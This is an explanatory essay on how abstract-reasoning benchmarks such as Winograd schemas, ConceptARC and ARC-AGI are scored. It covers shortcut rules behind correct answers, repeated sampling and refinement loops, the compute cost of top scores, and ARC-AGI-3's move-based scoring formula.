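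The deleted questions may not all have had faulty cues, since the program removes whatever simple classifiers find easy, and some questions may be easy for good reasons. For example, matching "exciting" to the thing the monkey likes arguably takes a little common sense. The deletions also left about a third of the remaining questions without their twins, which weakens the original safeguard. Kocijan and colleagues say that WinoGrande's questions are often flawed and don't come close to meeting Levesque's rules.

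Later models closed much of the gap. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists scores of 80.2% for the largest Llama 2 model, 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B and 87.5% for GPT-4. These scores alone don't show whether the newer models understand more or have found cues that the program missed.

Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped create the original challenge, conclude that solving Winograd schemas doesn't show that a system has common-sense reasoning. Part of their evidence was that the language models of 2022 often gave nonsensical answers, which is weak evidence about current models. But they also report that systems able to choose the right noun often couldn't give the right explanation, or even pick it from a list. Researchers had proposed asking for explanations as early as 2013, to guard against systems that pass the test without common sense.

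### Asking for the rule: ConceptARC

Beger and colleagues asked for explanations on ConceptARC, the collection of easy ARC-style puzzles. It has 160 puzzles, each about one of 16 simple ideas, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle has three test grids, which the researchers treated as separate tasks, for a total of 480.

The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids either as images or in the usual format, rows of digits that stand for colours. Each model had to state the rule and give the answer grid in a single reply. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which people recruited online saw the grids as images.

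The researchers then graded the rules by hand. A rule was "intended" if it captured the idea behind the puzzle, "unintended" if it fitted the examples some other way, and wrong if it didn't fit the examples.

In one task, the input is a row of colours and the answer is the middle one. A person wrote the rule as "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input." Claude gave the correct answer, but its rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by their digits, and take the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one.

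An invented version shows how both rules can work. Blue is 1, red is 2, green is 3 and yellow is 4.

| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, red, yellow | Red | All appear once, and the second smallest of 1, 2 and 4 is 2: red |
| Green, green, blue, green, green | Blue | Blue appears least often: blue |
| Yellow, blue, red | Blue | All appear once, and the second smallest of 4, 1 and 2 is 2: red |

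A test needs more than the first two rows to distinguish the rules. The third row distinguishes them because Claude's rule depends on which digit stands for which colour, and the designers chose the digits arbitrarily.

The best model, o3, answered 77.1% of the tasks correctly when given text grids and no tools, slightly more than the 73% for people. The comparison changes when the rules are also considered. This table shows what kind of rule accompanied the correct answers. Models marked "with Python" could write and run short programs.

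| Solver | Correct answers (% of tasks) | Intended rule (% of correct answers) | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 68.4 | 22.4 | 9.2 | 0 |
| o3 with Python | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Python | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Python | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People (shown images) | 73 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

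When o3 could use Python, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers. Without Python, o3's share was nearly 32%.

Many of the unintended rules used the digits, as Claude's did. Others replaced the intended idea with something that happened to match it. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude took the bottom shape to be the one whose cells filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule worked on the examples and would have worked on all three of the puzzle's test grids, so extra test grids of the same kind would not have exposed it.

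### Understanding without the right answer

The models scored much lower when given images. All three solved about 4 to 6% of the tasks without Python. With Python, o3 solved 29.2%, Claude 6.9% and Gemini 5.8%.

These scores understate what the models understood. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the image tasks, Gemini on 23.5% and Claude on 14.4%. They often worked out the rule but got the grid size wrong or slightly misplaced an object.

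On text, answer scores instead overstated how often o3 found the intended rule. With Python, it answered 75.6% of the tasks correctly but stated the intended rule on only about 57%. Its score was 46 points lower on images than on text when judged by answers, but only about 17 points lower when judged by rules. Anyone who looked only at the answers would have overestimated how much better o3 reasoned about digits than about images, because much of the difference lay in reading and drawing grids.

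### How good is the comparison with people?

The size of the gap between o3's 27% and people's 7% is uncertain because nobody could classify the rules behind 18.8% of people's correct answers, mostly because the person wrote something unclear or irrelevant. If all of those answers relied on unintended or wrong rules, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely. If the unclassified rules were like the others, the human figure would be about 9%. People's rules were therefore probably closer than o3's to what the designers intended.

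People also saw images while the models in the table saw digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would use them the way the models did. When o3 was given images, 30% of its correct answers still had unintended or wrong rules, so its shortcuts did not come only from being shown digits. But o3 was using Python and may have turned the images back into numbers.

Beger and colleagues reply that they are mainly disputing the inference people had drawn from high scores on these same digit grids to humanlike abstraction. The rules show that the scores alone don't support it. That seems right, whatever people would do with digits. Any set of examples fits more than one rule, so an unintended rule is not a mistake, but this doesn't undermine their point.

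The researchers checked whether each rule the model stated matched the grid it produced, and the two matched in more than 90% of cases. The model's explanations were therefore usually consistent with its answers, but it could still have found those answers by a method other than the rule it stated.

The main results come from one attempt at each task. When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, the overall percentages hardly changed, but a model's rule got the same grade all three times in only 54 to 56% of cases. Claude's rule for the middle colour therefore shows something models sometimes do, and Claude might well have given the intended rule on another attempt. The grading was fairly reliable. Four people graded the same 192 rules, and any two agreed about 85% of the time.

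### Replacing the digits with symbols

All three models date from 2025, and newer ones might not rely on the digits. Beger and colleagues ran a small check on OpenAI's later GPT-5.2. In the published evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, they replaced each digit with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark, and so on, but left the puzzles otherwise unchanged.

| Test | Digits, two runs (%) | Symbols, two runs (%) |
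|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2 and 80.8 | 63.2 and 67.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5 and 23.5 | 16.8 and 13.5 |

On ARC-AGI-1 the average fell by about 14 points, too much to attribute to chance with 400 tasks. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell by about eight points, but that set has fewer tasks, so the drop is less certain.

Beger and colleagues think the model had become too accustomed to the usual digits through training, which fits the evidence that Gemini 3 Deep Think knew the colour code. But symbols may also be harder to read. Language models process text in chunks, and a run of punctuation marks can form a single chunk, which would make the cells harder to count. Shuffling the digits, so that 1 means yellow and 4 means blue, would better separate these explanations because the grids would look as familiar as before. Even with symbols, GPT-5.2 solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so most of its success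 did not depend on the digits.

### Using one rule in five ways

Another way to check whether a model has grasped a rule is to ask it to use the rule in different tasks. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) did this with the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For each puzzle, the model had to write a program for the rule, identify which of five pairs of grids followed it, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

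The models solved 63 to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five new tests on only 21 to 58%. Gemini and Claude were nearly level on ordinary answers, but Gemini was 21 percentage points ahead on the five tests. On 50 puzzles the researchers wrote themselves, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass five tests instead of one. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. To see how much the variety of tests mattered, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had already passed every test. It failed at least one test in 25.5% of trials when it took each of the five once more, and failed at least once in 20.2% of trials when it took the same test five times. Repeating one test would therefore have produced most of these failures,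 and the variety added about five percentage points.

The study also has no human scores for the five tests. Many people who understand a colour puzzle well enough to solve it would fail the part that requires writing a program. The results are good evidence that one correct grid doesn't guarantee reliable use of the rule, but weaker evidence that models are worse at this than people.

### Ten test grids for every puzzle

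Mondorf and colleagues tested reliability more directly by giving each puzzle ten test grids. They used their puzzle generator to make 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each ConceptARC idea, and tested eight models whose weights anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%.

A model using a shortcut that works on only some grids would produce results like this, but so would a model that knows the right rule and makes occasional mistakes. Even a solver that gets 90% of grids right would get ten in a row right only 35% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues did not test people on these puzzles, but people would probably miss some too, since they got only 73% of the original ConceptARC grids right.

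One experiment suggests that having few examples is a large part of the problem. The researchers trained a very small model from scratch on the puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it solved all ten in 58.3%, more than any of the large models had managed with three. More examples rule out more wrong rules, but they also give the model more practice.

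Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models for signs of abstraction. Each layer of a language model represents the text it processes as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers just after the model had processed a puzzle's third example, when it had enough information to infer the rule. They then measured how often puzzles that shared a feature had more similar numbers than puzzles that did not. Chance would give 50%.

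In Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that required the same action, such as recolouring or moving objects, were closer together 73.4% of the time at the layer where this grouping was strongest. The figure was still 71.6% among puzzles that looked alike, so the model was not just grouping similar pictures. At the same layer, the figure was 64.5% for puzzles about the same ConceptARC idea and 57.7% for puzzles with the same rule for selecting which objects to change.

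This fits quite well with the Santa Fe results. In another of the Santa Fe puzzles, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini correctly said to remove two objects, but chose them by size and then by colour digit. Qwen's grouping was also weakest on how to choose the objects an action applies to. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different models and puzzles.

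Nobody has yet shown that models use these groupings to solve the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues propose testing this by changing the numbers for one puzzle to resemble those of another group, then checking whether the model starts to carry out that group's action.

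## Counting the search and compute behind a score

A model may need thousands of attempts to find the intended rule of a puzzle it has never seen, yet get the same score as a model that needed only one. The next check is to count the test-time compute by finding out how many attempts the system made, how it chose among them, and what they cost.

### How weak attempts add up

Suppose a model solves a certain puzzle with probability p on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one of k attempts is right is

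1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being right, at least one is right about 10% of the time in ten attempts, about 63% of the time in 100, and more than 99% of the time in 500.

Puzzles differ in difficulty, so the chance of solving one in a single run varies across a benchmark. In *Think Through a Bottleneck* (Zhu, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote a program for each of ARC-AGI-2's 120 public evaluation puzzles and revised any program that failed on the puzzle's examples. One run scored 51.9%. Over five runs, 62.8% of the puzzles had a right answer at least once, compared with the roughly 97% expected if every puzzle had been equally hard. The model must have solved some puzzles nearly every time and others hardly ever, and extra runs help only with the puzzles in between.

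The mix of difficulties also determines how quickly the score rises. A test might have equal numbers of four kinds of puzzle, which a model solves on 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of its attempts. With ten attempts per puzzle, the model would on average solve 19% of the puzzles at least once. That would rise to 43% with 100 attempts, 68% with 1,000 and 91% with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly the same number of points, so the scores lie close to a straight line on a chart that gives every tenfold increase the same width.

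### Choosing among the attempts

These percentages are coverage, the share of puzzles for which at least one attempt is right. A contestant has to submit one or two answers, so it also needs a way to pick them. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured how much the picking matters on MATH, a set of competition problems. Coverage for the small model Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem to 98.44% with 10,000. But when the researchers chose the final answer by majority vote or with a second model that scored the attempts, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

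Voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and its mistakes are spread across many different answers, a large vote will pick the right answer. But if it gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, that answer will win, and more votes make this more certain.

ARC puzzles offer a better method, because each comes with solved examples. If the attempts are computer programs, software can run them on the examples and discard any that give wrong outputs. Some wrong programs will survive, such as one that picks the thinnest stripe when the examples don't rule that out. Suppose 1% of a model's programs are right and another 0.5% fit the examples by luck. Out of 10,000 programs, about 150 survive, and 50 of those are wrong. Generating a million programs produces more survivors, but a third of them are still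 wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argues more generally that more compute cannot separate true passes from false ones when the checker is imperfect.

The examples in each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle are still a good way to check candidate programs. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) had the language model DeepSeek V3.2 write several programs per puzzle. Choosing the programs that best fitted the examples achieved about 95% of what a perfect choice among them would have. The main difficulty was writing any correct program, whereas on MATH it was recognising a correct answer.

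A checker that works for one model may not work for another. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends remeasuring a checker's error rate whenever the model producing the answers changes. It also warns that a majority vote among AI judges need not converge on the truth.

### Search without a language model

Entrants in the 2020 ARC contest used search with almost no learning. Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* describes how they wrote small programming languages for the puzzles, with operations such as finding, rotating or resizing the objects in a grid. A program then tried combinations of these operations until one turned every example input into the correct output.

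This method finds short rules quickly but rarely finds long ones, because 100 operations give 10,000 two-step combinations and 100 million four-step ones. The winner, who used the name icecuber, solved about a fifth of the private tasks.

The entries' combined 49% is a coverage figure, which counts a task as solved if any team solved it. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a score that a combined entry could have achieved. But a combined entry would have had to choose which team's answers to submit, so it would probably have scored less. A single entry using brute-force search later reached 40%.

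### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs

In June 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replaced the hand-written operations with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes a method with four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives the puzzle as images and as text, along with worked examples of careful reasoning, and writes about 5,000 Python programs.
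2. Software runs the programs on the puzzle's examples and picks 12 failed ones whose outputs came closest.
3. GPT-4o sees what those 12 programs produced and writes about 3,000 corrected versions.
4. The programs that fit all the examples vote on the test grid, and the three most popular answers become the submission.

On 100 of the public evaluation puzzles, this method solved 50%, with a standard error of five points. With two answers per puzzle instead of three, it solved 48%. The version that ARC Prize verified scored 43% on the semi-private puzzles, so familiarity with the published puzzles probably doesn't explain much of the result.

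Correcting the programs helped more than writing additional ones. Without corrections, the method solved 37% of the puzzles, and Greenblatt estimates that reaching 50% would have taken about 100,000 first drafts per puzzle with the best prompt.

Each doubling of the number of first drafts added about three percentage points. If that trend held, Greenblatt calculates, a score of 70% would take about two million programs per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues estimate that 85% would take about 100 million, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 puzzles. They conclude that a score can now be attributed only to a method together with a compute budget.

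### The o3 preview

OpenAI's o3 preview set the ARC-AGI-1 record in December 2024, and its score depended on its compute budget. ARC Prize tested it at two settings, which differed in how many samples, or separate attempts, it made at each task. The table gives results on the 100 semi-private tasks. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
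|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per task, first estimate | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| Cost per task, March 2025 estimate | about $200 | about $30,000 |
| Cost per task, December 2025 estimate | $26 | $4,560 |

The higher setting used about 172 times as much compute and scored 11.8 percentage points higher. Both settings used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra compute went to more attempts rather than longer ones. The time rose only about tenfold, presumably because many attempts ran in parallel.

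The estimated cost rose and then fell because ARC Prize changed the price it assumed, while the amount of computation stayed the same. The first revision used the price of o1-pro, an unusually expensive model. OpenAI had not released its computing costs when Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* covered that revision. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) remarked that the price had risen tenfold after people told him it would soon come down. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. All three estimates were based on what OpenAI charged for other models. The number of tokens is a more stable measure, although a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

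The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one behind the 87.5% headline, and it scored much lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at the released model's low setting and 53% at its medium setting, and less than 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at either.

### Refinement loops

Repeated sampling wastes information because no attempt builds on earlier failures. In a refinement loop, a system produces a solution, gets feedback on it, and uses the feedback to improve it. Greenblatt's correction step was a single round of this. Chollet and colleagues call refinement loops the defining theme of their 2025 contest. They include methods that adjust a model's weights using each puzzle's examples, as the contest winner NVARC did.

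In 2024, entrepreneur Jeremy Berman built an evolutionary search in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Python programs and software tested them on the examples. The best programs became the starting point for new variants. With up to 500 programs per task, this raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private test set from 14% to 53.6%, according to ARC Prize. Berman's 2025 version, described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, used plain English instructions instead of Python, along with a newer model. It scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per task, but only 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

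This table shows the scores and prices of several later systems on ARC-AGI-2. The last row is for the public evaluation tasks, and the others are for the semi-private ones.

| System | Score (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31 | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement loop | 54 | $31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 | $2.20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2 | $15.72 |
| Land's combination of three models | 72.9 | $38.99 |
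| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6 | $13.62 |
| Zhu's refinement loop | 88 | about $4 |

Poetiq, a company that builds software around other developers' models, added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score at 38 times the price. Commercial models also refine their answers internally. ARC Prize reports that on one ARC-AGI-1 task that both models solved, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Heavy computation therefore doesn't show that a task required it.

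Refinement can also produce shortcuts. If a program fails on the second example, the easiest correction is often a special case for that example. Zhu describes programs full of such patches, which fit every example but fail on the test grid. To prevent this, Zhu's method makes the model describe how to read the grid and what rule to apply, then discards the rest of its working. Corrections have to change the description, and the model then writes a new program from it. This raised GPT-5.5's score on a single run from 51.9% to 60.6%.

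The 88% in the table comes from a version of this method that submits two answers, as the rules allow. Zhu also reports 95% at about $11 per task, but that figure depends on an oracle, a selector that already knows which answer is right. It therefore measures coverage, or how often the right answer is among the candidates, and contestants could not reach it the same way because they have no oracle.

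Land (2026) found in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* that repeated refinement made results worse because the attempts became too similar. Land's system instead collects solutions from three companies' models and has AI judges read the reasoning behind them. The judges could pick out a right answer that most attempts had missed and that a majority vote would have rejected. The official cost of $38.99 probably overstates the computation involved. In a run on the public tasks, 84% of the requests to GPT-5.2 failed, and Land suspects that paying for repeated requests inflated the official cost. The public run cost about half as much and scored 76.1%.

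### Is a bought score a sign of understanding?

Sceptics hold that scores like these show search and not understanding. The score of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, rose linearly on a mathematics contest as its compute grew exponentially, just as Greenblatt's had on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published three months before the o3 result, points out that any brute-force search produces a similar curve. In the sceptics' view, a system that needs 100 guesses only appears intelligent, because people solve the puzzles by seeing a handful of possible rules and checking them.

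Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) examines how companies plot scores against compute, usually on a scale where each step multiplies the compute by ten. A straight line on such a chart means that each additional point in the score takes more compute than the last, even though it looks like steady progress. Ord calls this exponential growth in compute the signature of brute force, but grants that some refined methods show it too.

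When o3 appeared, Chollet took the other side, writing in ARC Prize's announcement that the result was not just brute force, since no amount of extra compute would have let GPT-4 match it. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning, with a model steering it towards promising ones. He had long recommended this kind of guided search as a route to general intelligence. But he also noted that another model has to evaluate chains of reasoning in English and may do so badly on unfamiliar problems, whereas software can test a Python program by running it.

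Greenblatt makes a similar case for GPT-4o. Picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would solve nothing, so the model's programs must already have been close to the right one. If solving these puzzles takes at least a little learning, and picking from 6,000 programs is not learning, then the model must have learned something from the examples. But it is doubtful that this result required any learning, because the brute-force entries of 2020 together solved about the same share of puzzles as Greenblatt's 50%.

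An invented example shows how much the model and the search each contribute. Suppose the right program has ten steps, each chosen from 100 possibilities, which makes 10²⁰ possible programs. If a model writes the right one once in 6,000 attempts, it has narrowed the choice by a factor of more than 10¹⁶, and the search has supplied the remaining factor of 6,000. In bits, the model supplied about 54 of the 66 needed and the search supplied the rest. The sceptics are right that the model couldn't solve the puzzle reliably, but "brute force" is a poor description of a search that tries so few of the possible programs. The calculation doesn't show whether the model narrowed the choice by working out the puzzle or by remembering similar ones.

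### How fast the cost fell

People who defend scores achieved with expensive compute also argue that the price soon stops mattering. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, calculate that the cost of a top score on ARC-AGI-1 fell about 390-fold in a year, from roughly $4,500 per task for the o3 preview to $11.64 for GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5%. The factor would be about 290 using the first estimate of o3's price and about 2,600 using the March 2025 estimate.

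Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the fall in price to fewer parallel attempts rather than better reasoning. Fewer attempts can explain the lower price, but they don't explain why the score rose. Cutting the o3 preview from 1,024 samples to six lowered its cost 175-fold, but also lowered its score to 75.7%. GPT-5.2 Pro cost less than half as much as that six-sample run and scored 15 points higher, so either its individual attempts were much better or it was much better at choosing among them.

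Comparing cheap systems with each other avoids most of this problem. The survey lists Gemini 3 Flash at 84.7% for $0.17 per task. That score is nine points higher than the six-sample o3 run's, at about 1/150 of the price.

The cost also fell faster than forecast. In January 2025 Ord estimated that the cost of achieving o3's higher score would take about five years to fall to $3 per puzzle, his figure for paying a person to solve one. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 93.0% for $1.88 per puzzle. Other estimates of the human cost range from about $0.30 to $5, so whether AI had become cheaper than people depends on which estimate is right.

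Cost per task excludes what developers spend before the test. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a small system that solves 29.5% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks for $0.0007 each, using less than a second of computation. Its developers first trained it on several large collections of ARC-style puzzles. Newer commercial models have probably also been trained on more such material than older ones, which may explain some of the fall in price.

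### What the curve can settle

A single score can't settle the dispute, because an old system with a large enough budget may match a new one with a small budget. Ord proposes comparing whole curves of score against spending. If a new model merely reaches the same scores at a fraction of the cost, its curve has shifted sideways, which is useful but modest progress. Better signs of progress are a steeper curve, where each increase in spending raises the score more, or a curve that levels off at a higher score.

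Chess gives an example of a steeper curve. Alpha-beta pruning makes minimax search more efficient by skipping moves that can't affect the final choice. At best, it halves the exponent in the computation required, so a program can look about twice as many moves ahead with the same computation.

Ord complained that OpenAI had never shown o1 and o3 at the same cost, so nobody could compare them fairly. Greenblatt's method allows a rough comparison with o3. It scored 50% on a sample of the public evaluation tasks, and Moghe and Chin put its cost at around $400 per puzzle. At its lower compute setting, the o3 preview solved 82.8% of those tasks for between $22 and $167 each, depending on the assumed price. At a gain of three points per doubling of the number of programs, Greenblatt's method would have needed about 2,000 times as many programs to match that score.

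That is good evidence that o3 could do more than GPT-4o could with a bigger budget, although training on public ARC puzzles helped it somewhat. It doesn't show which part of o3 caused the improvement. In a later essay, Ord argues that most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from their ability to use more computation while answering, and a smaller part from better reasoning at a given length.

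We can learn less from the available curves about how steep progress is. Vahdati and colleagues fit a line to the ARC-AGI-1 results and find that a tenfold increase in cost goes with about 15 more points. Poetiq's loop gained at almost exactly that rate on ARC-AGI-2. But the survey's line combines results from different models, so it doesn't show how much any one of them would gain from a larger budget. Gemini 3 Flash's result also shows how quickly a better model can exceed the scores such a line predicts.

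For a fair test, a developer would run its old and new models at the same range of budgets and plot the results beside those for plain repeated sampling and for humans. Ord points to a chart of machine-learning research tasks by the research organisation METR, in which human scores rise more steeply with time than any model's. Few ARC papers report enough to plot one point on such a chart. Of the 80 that Vahdati and colleagues checked, only nine gave both a score and a cost.

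## Limiting what a solver may spend

Developers can report how much computation a score took after a test, but few do, so the ARC Prize Foundation also sets limits in advance. In its yearly contests, every entry gets the same computer for the same number of hours. Commercial models on its leaderboard have no such limit, so the foundation lists their cost per task beside their score. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a solver gets less credit if it uses more moves than people needed.

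### The contest computer

The contests take place on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. Entrants upload their complete system, and Kaggle runs it on the hidden tasks without an internet connection. For ARC-AGI-2, each system can run for up to twelve hours on a computer with four L4 GPUs, which are fairly modest versions of the chips that run most AI models. For ARC-AGI-3, entries get one GPU for nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026).

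The internet ban keeps the hidden tasks from leaking, but it also excludes commercial models such as GPT and Claude. Entrants have to download a model or train their own, and it has to fit in the 96 gigabytes of memory on the contest computer's four L4 GPUs.

Nguyen and Trinh calculated how much reasoning this limit allows. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a downloadable model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It generates about 490 tokens per second on the ARC-AGI-2 computer. One run covers all 240 hidden tasks, which contain about 340 test grids.

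- 490 tokens per second × 43,200 seconds ≈ 21 million tokens
- 21 million tokens ÷ 340 test grids ≈ 62,000 tokens per grid

That is enough for one long attempt at every grid, but not for a second attempt of the same length.

The limit rules out the methods from the previous section that use the most tokens. At its higher setting, the o3 preview used 57 million tokens on one task, more than twice this model's allowance for the entire contest. Greenblatt's method wrote about 8,000 programs per puzzle, so this allowance would leave 11 tokens for each program. The allowance depends on the model, since a smaller one generates more tokens in the same time.

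A contest score also depends on how efficiently entrants run their models. Nguyen and Trinh first scored 26.81% with Qwen3.8-27B, then raised this to 44.03%, mostly by changing how they ran the model. They capped its thinking time and had it start a long first attempt at every grid before beginning any second attempts. They also had it write a Python program after each answer and checked the program on the puzzle's examples. ARC Prize had measured the original model at 42.4% with no time limit, so careful scheduling recovered about all of the score lost to the time limit.

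### Why should computation count?

Chollet's formula lowers a system's score for its priors and experience, but not for the computation it uses. The formula measures information by the length of the shortest program, regardless of how long that program takes to run.

Because of this omission, the formula would rate a program as highly intelligent even if it were useless in practice. For example, a short program could go through all possible programs, from the shortest to the longest, try each on a puzzle's examples, and submit the output of the first one that fits. It contains almost no information about the solution in advance and needs no practice beyond the examples. With unlimited time, it would solve every puzzle whose intended rule is the simplest one that fits. But there are about 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, and trying a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion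 years.

Chollet's 2019 paper acknowledges that its formula leaves out computation. It presents the formula as a measure of how efficiently a system uses information. It also lists other kinds of efficiency that one could add, including efficiency in the computation needed to find a solution, the computation needed to run it, and the time, energy and risk involved. Case and Danger cite the paper in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* to explain why efficiency is crucial to intelligence. With unlimited resources, they say, brute force could solve any task without intelligence.

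Contest organizers need to prevent entrants from replacing understanding with search, and a common time limit does this reasonably well even if the exact number of hours is arbitrary. There is still good reason to leave chip speed out of a definition of intelligence, since a program doesn't become more intelligent when someone runs it on a faster chip.

### Cost per task

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each model's score against its cost per task, so readers can see when a small gain in score took a large increase in spending. Organisers can also cap the cost. For a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize allowed entrants to use commercial models if reproducing their results cost less than $1,000.

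A cap in dollars is less stable than a cap on hardware, because a company can change its prices without changing its model. The reported cost of a contest entry may also overstate the computing time it used. Chollet and colleagues give the cost of the winning 2025 entry as $0.20 per task, or $48 for 240 tasks, which is one dollar for each of the 48 GPU-hours the rules allow. The figure is therefore probably the price of the whole allowance, and an entry that finished early might have cost much less.

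More reasoning can lower the total cost of a test. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games at several levels of reasoning effort. In one of the two test set-ups, the model scored 62.7% for $26,098 at the highest level, and 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning turned off. Presumably the model needed more moves when it reasoned less, and each move costs money.

Comparing these costs with human costs is harder. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 per session, or about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, 27 times as much. But ARC Prize points out that most of the testers' fee was for their time and willingness to take part. It estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. By that measure, Astra cost about 500,000 times as much as a person. This second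 comparison is unfair because it sets the full price of a commercial service against only the energy cost of a brain. A fair version would count only the electricity Astra used.

Cost per task also leaves out work done before the test. Case and Danger built AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. Guided by pattern-matchers based on core knowledge, it searches for a short program that reproduces a puzzle's examples. AlexNot solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks at $0.000035 each, less than a five-thousandth of the 2025 winner's cost. It can process all 240 hidden tasks on the contest computer in under five minutes.

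That is very cheap for a score that would have come third in 2025, though the contest used different tasks. The cost is low partly because the pattern-matchers already contain knowledge about the puzzles, like the programs engineers write for IQ tests. Anthropic's Claude models also helped with the code and research, so even a solver without a neural network benefited from neural networks that were expensive to train.

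### The price of a move

*ARC-AGI-3* considers several resources a solver might use, including data, time, computation and risk, and represents them all by the number of moves. Reasoning and running code don't count as moves, so a solver can think for any length of time between them.

The aim was to penalise blind trial and error. In the 2025 preview contest, the two best entries tried as many different moves as they could to find a winning combination by chance. People usually try a few things, work out what is going on, and then act on it.

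For each level that a solver completes, let h be the human baseline and a the number of moves the solver made. The score for the level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

If people need 10 moves and the solver needs 20, it gets (10/20)², or 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. The designers squared the ratio because a solver that took twice as many moves as people would otherwise still get 50%, which they thought too generous. The cap of 1.15 keeps a solver that finds a lucky shortcut on one level from gaining too much. (The technical report's equation puts the square outside the brackets, which would make the cap about 1.32. But its text gives 1.15, and so does the official scoring software, according to *VISTA* (2026).)

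Later levels are harder and count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. This table shows a worked example for an invented game with six levels.

| Level | Human baseline | Solver's moves | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 1.15 (capped from 2.25) | 3 | 3.45 |
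| 4 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 60 | not completed | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 10.23 and the weights to 21, so the solver scores 10.23/21, or 48.7%. Since it didn't complete level 6, it could not have scored more than 15/21, or 71.4%, however few moves it made on the other levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

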